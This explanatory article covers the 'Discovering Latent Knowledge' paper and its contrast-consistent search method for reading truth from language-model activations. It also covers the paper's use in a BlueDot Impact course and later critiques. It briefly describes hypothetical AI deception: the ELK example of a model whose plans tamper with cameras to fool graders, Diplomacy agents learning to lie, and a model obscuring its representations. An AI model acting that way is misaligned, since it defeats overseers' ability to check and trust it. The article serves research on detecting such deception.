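# The AI Safety Fundamentals recording of "Discovering Latent Knowledge": the paper, its critics and its place in the course

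## The recording and the course it was made for

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* is a machine-learning paper by Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. It appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and as a poster at ICLR 2023, one of the field's main conferences. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* investigates whether a language model's internal computations contain the right answer to a yes-no question, and whether someone who doesn't already know the answer could extract it from them. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for an internal signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

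BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that teaches courses on AI safety, includes a 37-minute reading of the paper in its podcast *AI Safety Fundamentals*. The reading is part of the material for Alignment 201, an advanced course on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them.

### Latent knowledge, activations and probes

The paper's title echoes *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. This problem is known as ELK, and the report's main example concerns cameras.

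Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. A planning algorithm then searches through many such series and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some series include tampering with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, so its computation contains information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show.

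The obvious remedy is to ask the model, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, describes some variation on asking as the most common approach in practice. But developers can reward only the answers they can grade, and the graders see only the footage. A model that reports what a person watching the footage would conclude therefore gets the same reward as one that reports what happened. Their answers differ only when there is tampering that the graders miss, which is the case that matters. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

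The LessWrong post *Article review: discovering latent knowledge*, a response to the Burns paper, claims that solving the problem would far exceed every other achievement in AI safety to date, because people could then ask a system whether it was planning to kill them. That is true only if the solution works on a system whose answers nobody can check, which is much harder than achieving good accuracy on questions with known answers. Christiano and colleagues called the problem central to alignment and left it open.

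"Discovering Latent Knowledge" looks for the answer in a model's activations, also known as hidden states. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its activations are the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that each layer computes for every word or fragment of a word. Latent knowledge here means information about what is true that the model holds internally, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. The term need not imply that the model understands or believes anything.

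Researchers read activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In the usual recipe a researcher takes statements already labelled true or false, runs each one through the model, stores the activations from one layer and fits a weight to each number in the list. If h stands for the list of activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, the probe computes

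p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. When p turns out accurate on statements that the probe has not met before, information that tracks truth is present at that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Two things remain open even then. The model may make no use of that information when it writes an answer, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanied truth in the examples.

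Probes of this kind were already standard by the time of the paper, and *Unit 6*, on interpretability, in the 2023 edition of BlueDot Impact's introductory alignment course includes a reading on them. The usual way of training a probe fails in the camera case because it needs labels, and nobody can correctly label footage when they don't know that someone has tampered with it. Burns and colleagues proposed training the probe without labels.

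### The episode

Perrin Walker of TYPE III AUDIO, a producer of narrated articles, reads the paper. The episode lasts 37 minutes and 9 seconds, and its description is just the paper's abstract. BlueDot wrote its own guidance for some later recordings. In the description of a reading on Anthropic's constitutional AI, for instance, it listed the sections that listeners in a hurry should concentrate on.

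The chapter marks follow the paper's numbered headings, from the problem and the method through the experimental set-up to the results. The last mark, at 31:45, is for section 3.3.3, where the authors argue that truth is a prominent feature of the activations and so fairly easy to find. The related work section and the discussion, where the authors state the limitations of their method, come later and have no marks.

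The recording runs for another 5 minutes and 24 seconds after 31:45. That is probably longer than section 3.3.3 alone needs, so Walker may well read on into the closing sections, but the chapter list doesn't show whether he does. Listeners who navigate by the chapter marks won't find the limitations and will need to look them up in the written paper.

The paper is also hard to follow by ear. CCS consists of a few short equations, and a listener has to remember the symbols from one to understand the next. The results are in two tables, where a reader can quickly see whether a gain holds for every model or comes from one or two. A listener can follow an average but can hardly work out the variation behind it from percentages read aloud.

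The transfer plots lose the most in audio. Each is a grid with the training question sets along one side and the test sets along the other, and the shade of each cell shows the probe's accuracy. These plots provide much of the evidence that a single probe works across different kinds of question. A listener can hear the sentence that sums up the grid but cannot check it against the cells where accuracy is low.

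The podcast directory podm8 lists the episode in the general alignment feed of BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* with the date 13 May 2023, about five months after the preprint. This is probably the date of a bulk upload rather than of the recording, because a second directory, My Podcast Data, lists seventeen other readings in BlueDot Impact's alignment feed with the same date.

That second directory lists ten readings, including the ELK report, under 17 June 2024. Podm8's copy lists one of the ten, *Toy Models of Superposition*, under 13 May 2023. BlueDot may therefore have reissued some of its audio in 2024, so the later date doesn't reliably show when a reading first came out. May 2023 remains the best available date for the Burns episode.

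BlueDot also has a separate feed for Alignment 201. Apple's listing of that feed shows six episodes, without dates, and the Burns paper is not one of them. In the general feed, five of the six carry the June 2024 date and the sixth is dated 29 May 2024. It is unclear from these listings when the Burns reading was added to the separate feed.

### Alignment 201

BlueDot Impact grew out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The team running the group's AI safety courses founded BlueDot in 2022 to continue them. Richard Ngo, who at the time worked on governance at OpenAI and had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind, designed the introductory alignment course and then compiled the sequel.

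In his announcement, Ngo described Alignment 201 as a curriculum that should prepare people to follow current research discussions. He assumed they had read the introductory curriculum and taken courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning, or had equivalent knowledge. Even so, he advised most people who planned to work on alignment to get considerably more practical experience of machine learning first. He meant the curriculum mainly for independent reading at first, and expected to turn it into a discussion course after a small pilot. A reader of his Effective Altruism Forum post later asked about the timing of such a course, but nobody in the thread replied, and it is unclear whether the pilot took place.

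Ngo planned a nine-week course. The first five weeks cover the alignment problem in more depth, splitting tasks into parts that people can supervise, preventing misgeneralisation (a model carrying the wrong lesson from its training into new situations), interpretability, and reasoning about reasoning. In weeks six and seven, participants follow one of three tracks: eliciting latent knowledge, agent foundations, or the science of deep learning. They spend the last two weeks on a literature review or a project proposal. BlueDot Impact's website divides the same material into nine units, but each track counts as one unit, so a participant who picks one track works through seven of the nine.

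"Discovering Latent Knowledge" is the second of six core resources in Unit 4 of BlueDot Impact's course. The unit covers interpretability and has an estimated reading time of 3 hours and 40 minutes. The other five resources are about how networks work internally: how models pack more features into their activations than they have dimensions, how a small network learns to do arithmetic, which components of GPT-2 identify whom a sentence refers to, and where a model stores a fact. "Discovering Latent Knowledge" is about recovering a model's answer rather than explaining the mechanism that produces it.

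The Burns paper would have fit more obviously in the track on eliciting latent knowledge, but BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, which contains that track, doesn't list it. The unit lists the ELK report, two items on ARC's prize competition for proposed solutions, and a theoretical paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. All participants study interpretability, so everyone who follows the course reads the proposed method. The tracks are optional, so only those who choose the one on eliciting latent knowledge go on to read the report that sets out the problem, two weeks later. Someone who comes to the recording through Unit 4 may therefore never have read about the tampered cameras.

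BlueDot does not say when the paper was added to the list. It could not have been added before December 2022, and a later addition would not be unusual, since Ngo described the curriculum as still under revision when he announced it.

Unit 4 includes no critique of the paper in its core resources or its three optional ones, although critiques exist. They include work at Google DeepMind that Varma (2024) presented in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. The course instead offers a general caution from Ngo, who told readers not to assume a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction in the curriculum, and to form their own view of whether a technique might scale up to much more capable systems. That is sound advice, but it's hard to act on for a listener who has only the paper to go on.

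The interpretability unit of BlueDot's 2023 introductory course does not list "Discovering Latent Knowledge". A later edition of the course includes it, along with the ELK report, among the 21 optional readings for *Unit 6*, on mechanistic interpretability. The unit's core readings include *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay sceptical of the whole field's usefulness.

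Alignment 201 no longer runs, but its unit pages and their reading lists are still online. BlueDot Impact lists four current courses in a 2026 guide for groups that want to use its materials. They cover AGI strategy, technical AI safety, frontier AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot Impact still teaches probes, and *Unit 4* of its technical course, on interpretability, opens with an article on what probing classifiers are and whether they help people understand AI models.

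### Companion recordings

Three other recordings are directly relevant to the paper. Walker's hour-long reading of the ELK report is the better starting point for a listener who wants to know why anyone would search a model's activations for answers.

Burns also wrote a companion post for readers already concerned with alignment, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, and a recording of it is available on Podbean. He goes well beyond the experiments in arguing that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and that it may be possible to recover "superhuman beliefs" from a model's internal representations without any supervision. He calls the post a rough sketch and warns that he often changes his mind, so it is best read as what he hoped the method would lead to.

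The third is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper with Burns as first author. Walker reads it in 35 minutes, and the general feed dates the episode to 26 March 2024. The paper addresses the same worry through training. To simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. When they added a term that rewarded confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Unlike CCS, which uses no labels, this method trains the strong model on flawed ones.

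## The authors' case: finding truth in activations without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted to do without labels because they thought the usual ways of training a language model can teach it to write falsehoods. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for keeping users engaged may learn to write whatever is compelling. Human raters can reward only what they can check, as in the camera example. In each case training rewards something other than truth, so the authors doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

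In his companion post, Collin Burns describes a future model, GPT-n, that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good at predicting articles nobody has written yet. Such a model would hold information that no person has, and nobody could label its claims as true or false. Its developers could restrict it to claims that people can check, which would waste much of its ability, or let it make other claims and accept that some false ones would get through.

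Burns also had a methodological reason for avoiding labels. Human feedback may work on current models only because people can still judge the answers, so its success is weak evidence about models whose answers they can't judge. A method without human input works the same way on easy questions and on questions no person can answer, so a good result on the easy ones is stronger evidence about the hard ones. Burns was strict about excluding human input and avoided the model's own answers too, because a model such as GPT-3 mostly predicts what a person would write.

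The authors had reasons to expect that a search without labels could succeed. If a passage has been accurate so far, its next sentence probably will be too, so keeping track of accuracy helps a model predict text. Neural networks also tend to represent useful properties simply, often as a direction in the activations, which a weighted sum can pick out. Finally, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and few other properties share this logical structure.

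### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS starts with each question written out twice, once with each possible answer. In one of the authors' examples, a film review reads "I loved this movie." and the question is whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The two texts are identical except for the answer at the end, which is "positive" in x+ and "negative" in x−. Exactly one text in this contrast pair is correct, and CCS requires no label identifying which.

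The researcher runs both texts through the model and stores the activations at the last word fragment, normally from the last layer. The two lists of numbers differ partly because one text is correct and the other isn't, and partly because the texts end in different words. The difference in wording is a serious problem because a probe could give 1 to every text ending in "positive" and 0 to every text ending in "negative". That probe would be perfectly confident and consistent without identifying which text is correct.

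Burns and colleagues therefore average the activations of all the x+ texts and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same separately for the x− texts. If h(x) stands for the activations and μ+ and μ− for the two averages, the normalised activations g are

g(x+) = h(x+) − μ+

g(x−) = h(x−) − μ−

Suppose one number in the list averages 5 when the text ends in "positive" and 1 when it ends in "negative". Normalisation subtracts these averages, so a review that gives 5.3 and 0.8 is left with 0.3 and −0.2. This removes the large gap between the two words and leaves only how this review differs from the average one. The authors also rescale the activations, which they describe as helpful but not essential. Critics later disputed whether subtracting an average removes every trace of the appended word.

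### The two losses

The probe has the standard form, now applied to the normalised activations: p(x) = σ(w·g(x) + b). CCS adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It is not enough on its own, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also has zero loss. The confidence loss penalises that solution. It is the square of the smaller probability, so it is zero only when the probe gives at least one answer a probability of 0. The confidence loss is not enough on its own either, because it is also zero for a probe that outputs 0 for every text, which gives both answers a probability of 0.

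To answer a question, the researcher averages the two estimates that the answer in x+ is right:

prediction = ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

A value above 0.5 counts as a vote for x+. The table gives the losses and predictions for a few possible outputs.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
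| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

The authors train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. That choice needs no labels either.

A probe that ignores its input and outputs the same p every time has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), a set of follow-up experiments, Fabien Roger found that a trained CCS probe sometimes had a loss above 0.20 on questions outside the training set, so by the method's own measure it did worse than a constant probe. Its accuracy still stayed high. This can happen when, as in the last row of the table, the probe gives both answers a high probability, which produces a loss of 1.13, but the prediction still narrowly favours x+.

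Burns replied that he cared more about accuracy than about the loss. He added that researchers can always include the questions they want answered in the training data, because CCS needs no labels. That is reasonable for someone with a fixed list of questions, but it means the individual outputs are a poor guide to how likely a statement is to be true.

### Which group is the true one?

A probe that outputs 1 for every correct text and 0 for every incorrect one has a loss of zero. Reversing all its outputs also gives a loss of zero, even though the reversed probe gets every question wrong. When the outputs are less extreme, the two losses can differ a little. For example, reversing 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. But which version has the lower loss depends only on whether the original pair adds up to more or less than one, which has nothing to do with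 the correct answer. CCS therefore sorts texts into two groups without identifying which group is true.

In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and used the more accurate one. Under this rule no probe can score below 50%. A probe that answered 400 questions at random would average about 52%, and one that got 30% right would score 70%. A reviewer of Burns's post objected in January 2024 that this gives CCS an advantage over competing methods and weakens the claim that it uses no labels. The objection is fair, because choosing between two labellings takes very little information from the labels but can change the measured accuracy a great deal.

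The paper's appendix proposes a way to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so a sentence that joins them with "and" must be false. The group that sentence lands in is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can handle such combinations, and the authors didn't use it in their evaluations. *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used this idea to make CCS fully unsupervised.

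### Accuracy on ten datasets

The authors tested six models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are built to analyse text rather than write it. GPT-J writes one word fragment at a time, while T5, UnifiedQA and T0 process the input with one part of the network and write the answer with another.

The ten datasets cover review sentiment, article topics, whether one text implies another, story endings, causes and effects, yes-no questions and everyday physical reasoning. "Knowledge" here therefore includes much classification and reading comprehension. For example, a correct answer about a film review depends on the review rather than on facts about the world.

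The authors took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 where no more existed. They trained on 60% and tested on the rest, with about nine differently worded prompts per dataset. They also balanced the labels so that each of the two answers was correct equally often. This requires knowing the answers, so a researcher with unanswered questions could not do it.

The authors compare their method with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often a model is right when asked directly, without worked examples. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the authors also report a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until each answer gets half the predictions. They also trained a probe on the same activations with correct labels, as a supervised ceiling. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent and the average standard deviation across prompts.

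| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 | Spread without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 | 2.4 |

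CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by four points on average and roughly halves the spread across prompts. The authors put the standard error at no more than 0.8 points for the 3,800 separate questions in the test sets, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which ones were sampled.

However, the calculation doesn't cover the choice of models, and the gain varies widely between them. T5 gains 12.7 points, while RoBERTa loses 2.2. The average gain for the four models other than T5 is under two points.

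The authors left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. This inflates its zero-shot accuracy, so the exclusion is fair, although including T0 would cut the average gain to about 1.2 points. The supervised probe reached 90.5% on T0's activations and CCS only 77.6%, so CCS missed a lot of information in them.

Across the other five models, CCS is 12.5 points below the supervised ceiling. Part of that gap may arise because a supervised probe also learns from the labels what the task is. The authors were not mainly trying to beat zero-shot. Burns wrote that before the experiments he hadn't been sure anyone could classify unlabelled activations better than chance.

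CCS might still have been recovering only what the model would have answered. Besides running tests with misleading prompts and middle layers, the authors checked this possibility using a version of DeBERTa with no extra training for classification. They put the answer word in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the end should contain little information about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, against 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

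### One probe for many tasks

A probe that works on one dataset might have learned a quirk of that dataset, such as which of two answers tends to be correct. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including tasks with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The authors suggest that correct and incorrect answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks such as sentiment, which would make these tasks good training material. They conclude that models may have a representation related to truth common to many tasks.

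Less carries over between tasks than it may seem, because the authors normalised the activations separately for each dataset. They reused the probe's weights on the new task but calculated the averages for normalisation from that task's own texts. If they also chose the better of the two labellings for each test set, as their general rule implies, a probe would still score well even if its true and false groups swapped places between tasks.

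Training one probe on all the datasets together is a stricter test, since the same weights have to work for every task. The average accuracy was 71.5%, about the same as with separate probes, and T0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.8%. Roger repeated the test with UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90%, and he also found no significant loss from using one probe. This is good evidence that the tasks share something in the activations, but it doesn't establish that what they share is truth.

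CCS also needs few examples. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, with 32 random draws at each size. A single pair was sometimes enough for good accuracy, although results varied widely between datasets. For each model and dataset, they used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can't be identified without labels. The averages for normalisation must also have come from more than one pair, because with only one pair each text's activations would equal the average, and subtracting it would leave only zeros.

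The authors take these results as evidence that truth is a prominent feature. A simpler variant, which uses the direction along which the normalised pairs differ most, did almost as well.

### Burns's argument about superhuman models

People already know the answers in all ten datasets. On such questions, a probe for what is true and a probe for what a person would say is true give nearly the same results. Burns suspects that current models represent only something like what a person would say. For a model that knows more than people do, he needs a way to distinguish the model's own view from what a person would say.

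His proposal rests on the hypothesis that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning features that satisfy the same logical constraints as truth. It may be useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it, unless the prompt calls for it. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could use CCS to find one such feature, search again for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a complete list.

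If the list of candidates is short, it takes little extra information to identify the model's beliefs. Burns usually imagines one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thinks even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, might not be very different.

Burns would try to supply those bits without labels too. On questions too hard for any person, the feature for what a human would say should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. A model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, and that feature could be just as confident. Burns's test for this case is more tentative. A simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representation than from the honest one.

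The paper tests none of this. It doesn't count truth-like features, and Burns says explicitly that it doesn't show whether future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer. He also assumes that the model isn't trying to obscure its representations. The proposal is best treated as a research plan whose first step, finding a truth-like feature without labels, has some experimental support.

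### Limits the authors state

CCS handles only questions with two clear-cut answers, and its probabilities are not calibrated. Burns adds that it sometimes does no better than chance and seems less reliable on models that generate text one token at a time, for reasons he didn't understand well. GPT-J, the only such model among the six in the paper, has the lowest CCS accuracy. This weakness is significant because Burns hopes eventually to apply the method to GPT-style models.

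More basically, the activations must contain a direction that separates true from false. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must be able to judge whether the input is true and must do so as it processes the text. They don't know exactly when this holds. Burns illustrates the worry with MuZero, a game-playing system with superhuman concepts that have no connection to language. A language model might likewise have learned something about the world without applying it to the sentence it is processing. A probe on that sentence's activations would then find nothing, with or without labels.

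The authors did not test deliberate lying either, although it is part of their motivation. They gave the example of AI agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards players for deceiving each other. Such agents might learn to lie convincingly while their activations still contained the information that they were lying. The authors knew of no existing way to evaluate this. They proposed lie detection as a stress test for future work and expected that CCS might need changes to ensure it recovers what is true rather than what the model says.

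## Does the method find truth or only the most prominent feature?

Burns and colleagues argue that few features other than truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation, so a CCS probe that meets this condition has probably found something close to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind disputed this a year later in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the paper behind Varma's talk. They argue that any yes-no property of the questions can meet the condition equally well, and that CCS finds whichever property is most prominent in the activations. Varma said in his talk that the team had started out fairly optimistic about the approach.

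### A perfect score for any property

Their first theorem is short enough to check by hand, using three questions and a property unrelated to the answers, such as whether the question begins with "Is". In this example, h is 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 if it doesn't. The probe outputs h for the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the text ending in "No".

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Prediction |
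|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (No) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Yes) |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Yes) |

The probe has a perfect loss and gets two of the three questions wrong. The same happens for every choice of h, as substituting it into the two losses shows:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

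confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))], which equals h. Every way of dividing the questions into two groups therefore has a zero-loss probe, and n questions can be divided in 2ⁿ ways.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the team proved a second theorem for probes with less extreme outputs. Start with any probe and any division of the questions, and reverse the probe's outputs on just those questions where it disagrees with the division. The new probe matches the division exactly and has the same loss as the old one. (This requires a slightly corrected confidence loss, which treats outputs near 1 and outputs near 0 alike.)

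The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of the activations may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. The theorems also don't refute the claim by Burns and colleagues, which was about the features that language models actually represent, because a model has no reason to represent most of the 2ⁿ divisions. They do show that a low loss by itself is no evidence of truth. If CCS finds truth, the reason must lie in the model, the prompt or the training procedure, and only experiments can test that.

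### How a distracting word reaches the probe

Both texts in a contrast pair contain the same question, so it isn't obvious how CCS could pick up a property of the question. A probe that detected the word "Is" would give both texts the same output and have a high consistency loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, and a combination can differ within a pair even when one of its parts doesn't.

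Suppose every film review in a dataset ends with an irrelevant word, "Banana" or "Shed". Suppose also that one number in the activations is +1 for the "positive" text and −1 for the "negative" text in every "Banana" pair, and the reverse in every "Shed" pair. This number averages zero over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" texts, so normalisation doesn't change it. A probe that uses it can reach almost zero loss while classifying every review that ends in "Banana" as positive.

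Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. They also tried two standard unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (which finds the direction along which data vary most), on the differences between the paired activations.

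On ordinary film reviews, all these methods classified sentiment well. When the team appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). Many, but not all, of the CCS probes instead identified the appended word with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified sentiment well, so the information about sentiment was still there, though it was no longer the most prominent difference.

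Real datasets don't have "Banana" appended to their examples, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the sentiment of the review itself. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the team had to repeat the opinion several times before the effect became clear.

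The prompt stated that everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers, and then continued with "I think it is", so a reader would expect Alice's word to come next. The team also notes that the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer, so a probe could get Alice's opinion right merely by detecting whether the two words match. The experiment shows that the probes missed the review's sentiment, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla represents what Alice believes.

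A third experiment avoided the matching words. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt included three examples answered by Alice. She answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies because, according to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". She expressed no opinion on the text that followed. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer.

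This result is the most worrying of the three for Burns's purposes, because the probes had apparently followed a character's implied view, but it is also the least secure. Instruction-tuned T5 was accurate on all topics, and probes on ordinary T5 seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result in three further models, where CCS remained accurate. They also found weaker effects than the DeepMind team did for Alice's stated opinion, but the random-word result held up well in their tests.

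Prompt wording can affect a probe's accuracy even when nobody intended it as a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. Laurito and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B on a similar dataset suggest that such an instruction makes the relevant information easier for an unsupervised method to find, rather than making the model evaluate the answers more carefully. The instruction raised the accuracy of the top principal component from 66% to 79%, but a supervised probe scored 81% with or without it, so the information was equally available in both cases.

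Roger had seen something similar in GPT-J. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on the last layer but didn't reduce the accuracy of a supervised probe. CCS lost less accuracy eight layers earlier, and he advised against using only the last layer of GPT-style models.

### Does the consistency loss do any work?

If CCS mainly finds prominent features, a method that selects only for prominence should do about as well. Burns and colleagues had already tested one. They subtracted the normalised activations of each x− from those of its x+, found the direction along which these differences vary most, and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This top principal component averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

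Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that most of the method's performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may matter little. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and add that CCS and principal component analysis give the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, since any two methods will tend to agree on easy questions. The averages also leave out T0, where CCS scored 77.6% and the top principal component 65.3%.

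There is a further complication, because the simpler method contains a consistency condition of its own. Let a and b be the projections of g(x+) and g(x−) onto some direction, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. Normalisation makes both a and b average zero, so

variance of (a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

As Laurito and colleagues point out, the first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If a is 2 and b is −2, the pair contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, and if both are 2, it contributes nothing. When Farquhar and colleagues apply principal component analysis to differences between paired texts, it therefore takes consistency into account, although they describe it as ignoring consistency entirely. Emmons is still right that the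 specific loss adds little to accuracy. The accuracy comes mainly from comparing two texts that differ only in the answer.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS does well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss.

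Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to stop the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Schouten and Bloem prevented that solution by other means, and accuracy didn't recover. They conclude that the confidence loss also pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. A direction with hardly any variation is trivially consistent because every output is close to 0.5, so consistency is meaningful only relative to how much the texts vary along that direction. Their result strongly supports the critics' account because it traces the preference for prominent features to the loss itself.

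Schouten and Bloem then rewrote the objective so that a standard calculation solves it exactly, with no random starting point. They look for directions along which the sum of the two paired activations varies much less than the individual activations do, since exact opposites always sum to zero. The new method is about as accurate as CCS and ranks all the directions, so a researcher can see whether one contrast stands out or several are similarly strong. Fry, Fallows and colleagues had earlier proposed a different replacement for the loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), and found tentative signs that it was more accurate.

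The ranking was useful on COPA, one of the ten datasets in the original paper, in which the model has to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event. Nobody had added a distraction to this dataset, yet CCS had a median accuracy of 55% over 30 random starts. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. For a host who served dinner, "His guests were gracious" was at one end and "His guests went hungry" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. This is better evidence for the critics than "Banana" and "Shed", because the competing feature was already in the data. But Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to recognise the first direction as sentiment, and they needed correct labels to establish that the second was closer to truth.

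### One direction or many?

Roger's reanalysis confirmed that a single CCS probe can serve many datasets, but it raised a different doubt about what that probe had found. He first tested untrained probes with random weights, which averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation lets a researcher reverse the answers of a probe that scores below 50%. He recommended using the accuracy of random probes, instead of 50%, as the baseline for future work, and Burns agreed.

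Roger described the improvement from training as real but not huge. Burns objected that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both descriptions are accurate, but the high baseline suggests that on easy tasks the difference between right and wrong answers shows up in a great many directions.

Roger showed this more directly in his next experiment, which was based on an idea from Nora Belrose. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's weights to be at right angles to those of all the earlier probes. Accuracy fell only slightly across the 20, especially on UnifiedQA. He concluded that there are many truth-like features. Because combinations of good probes are often good probes too, he also concluded that picking out the model's beliefs could take at least 20 bits of information,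 compared with the one to three Burns had hoped for.

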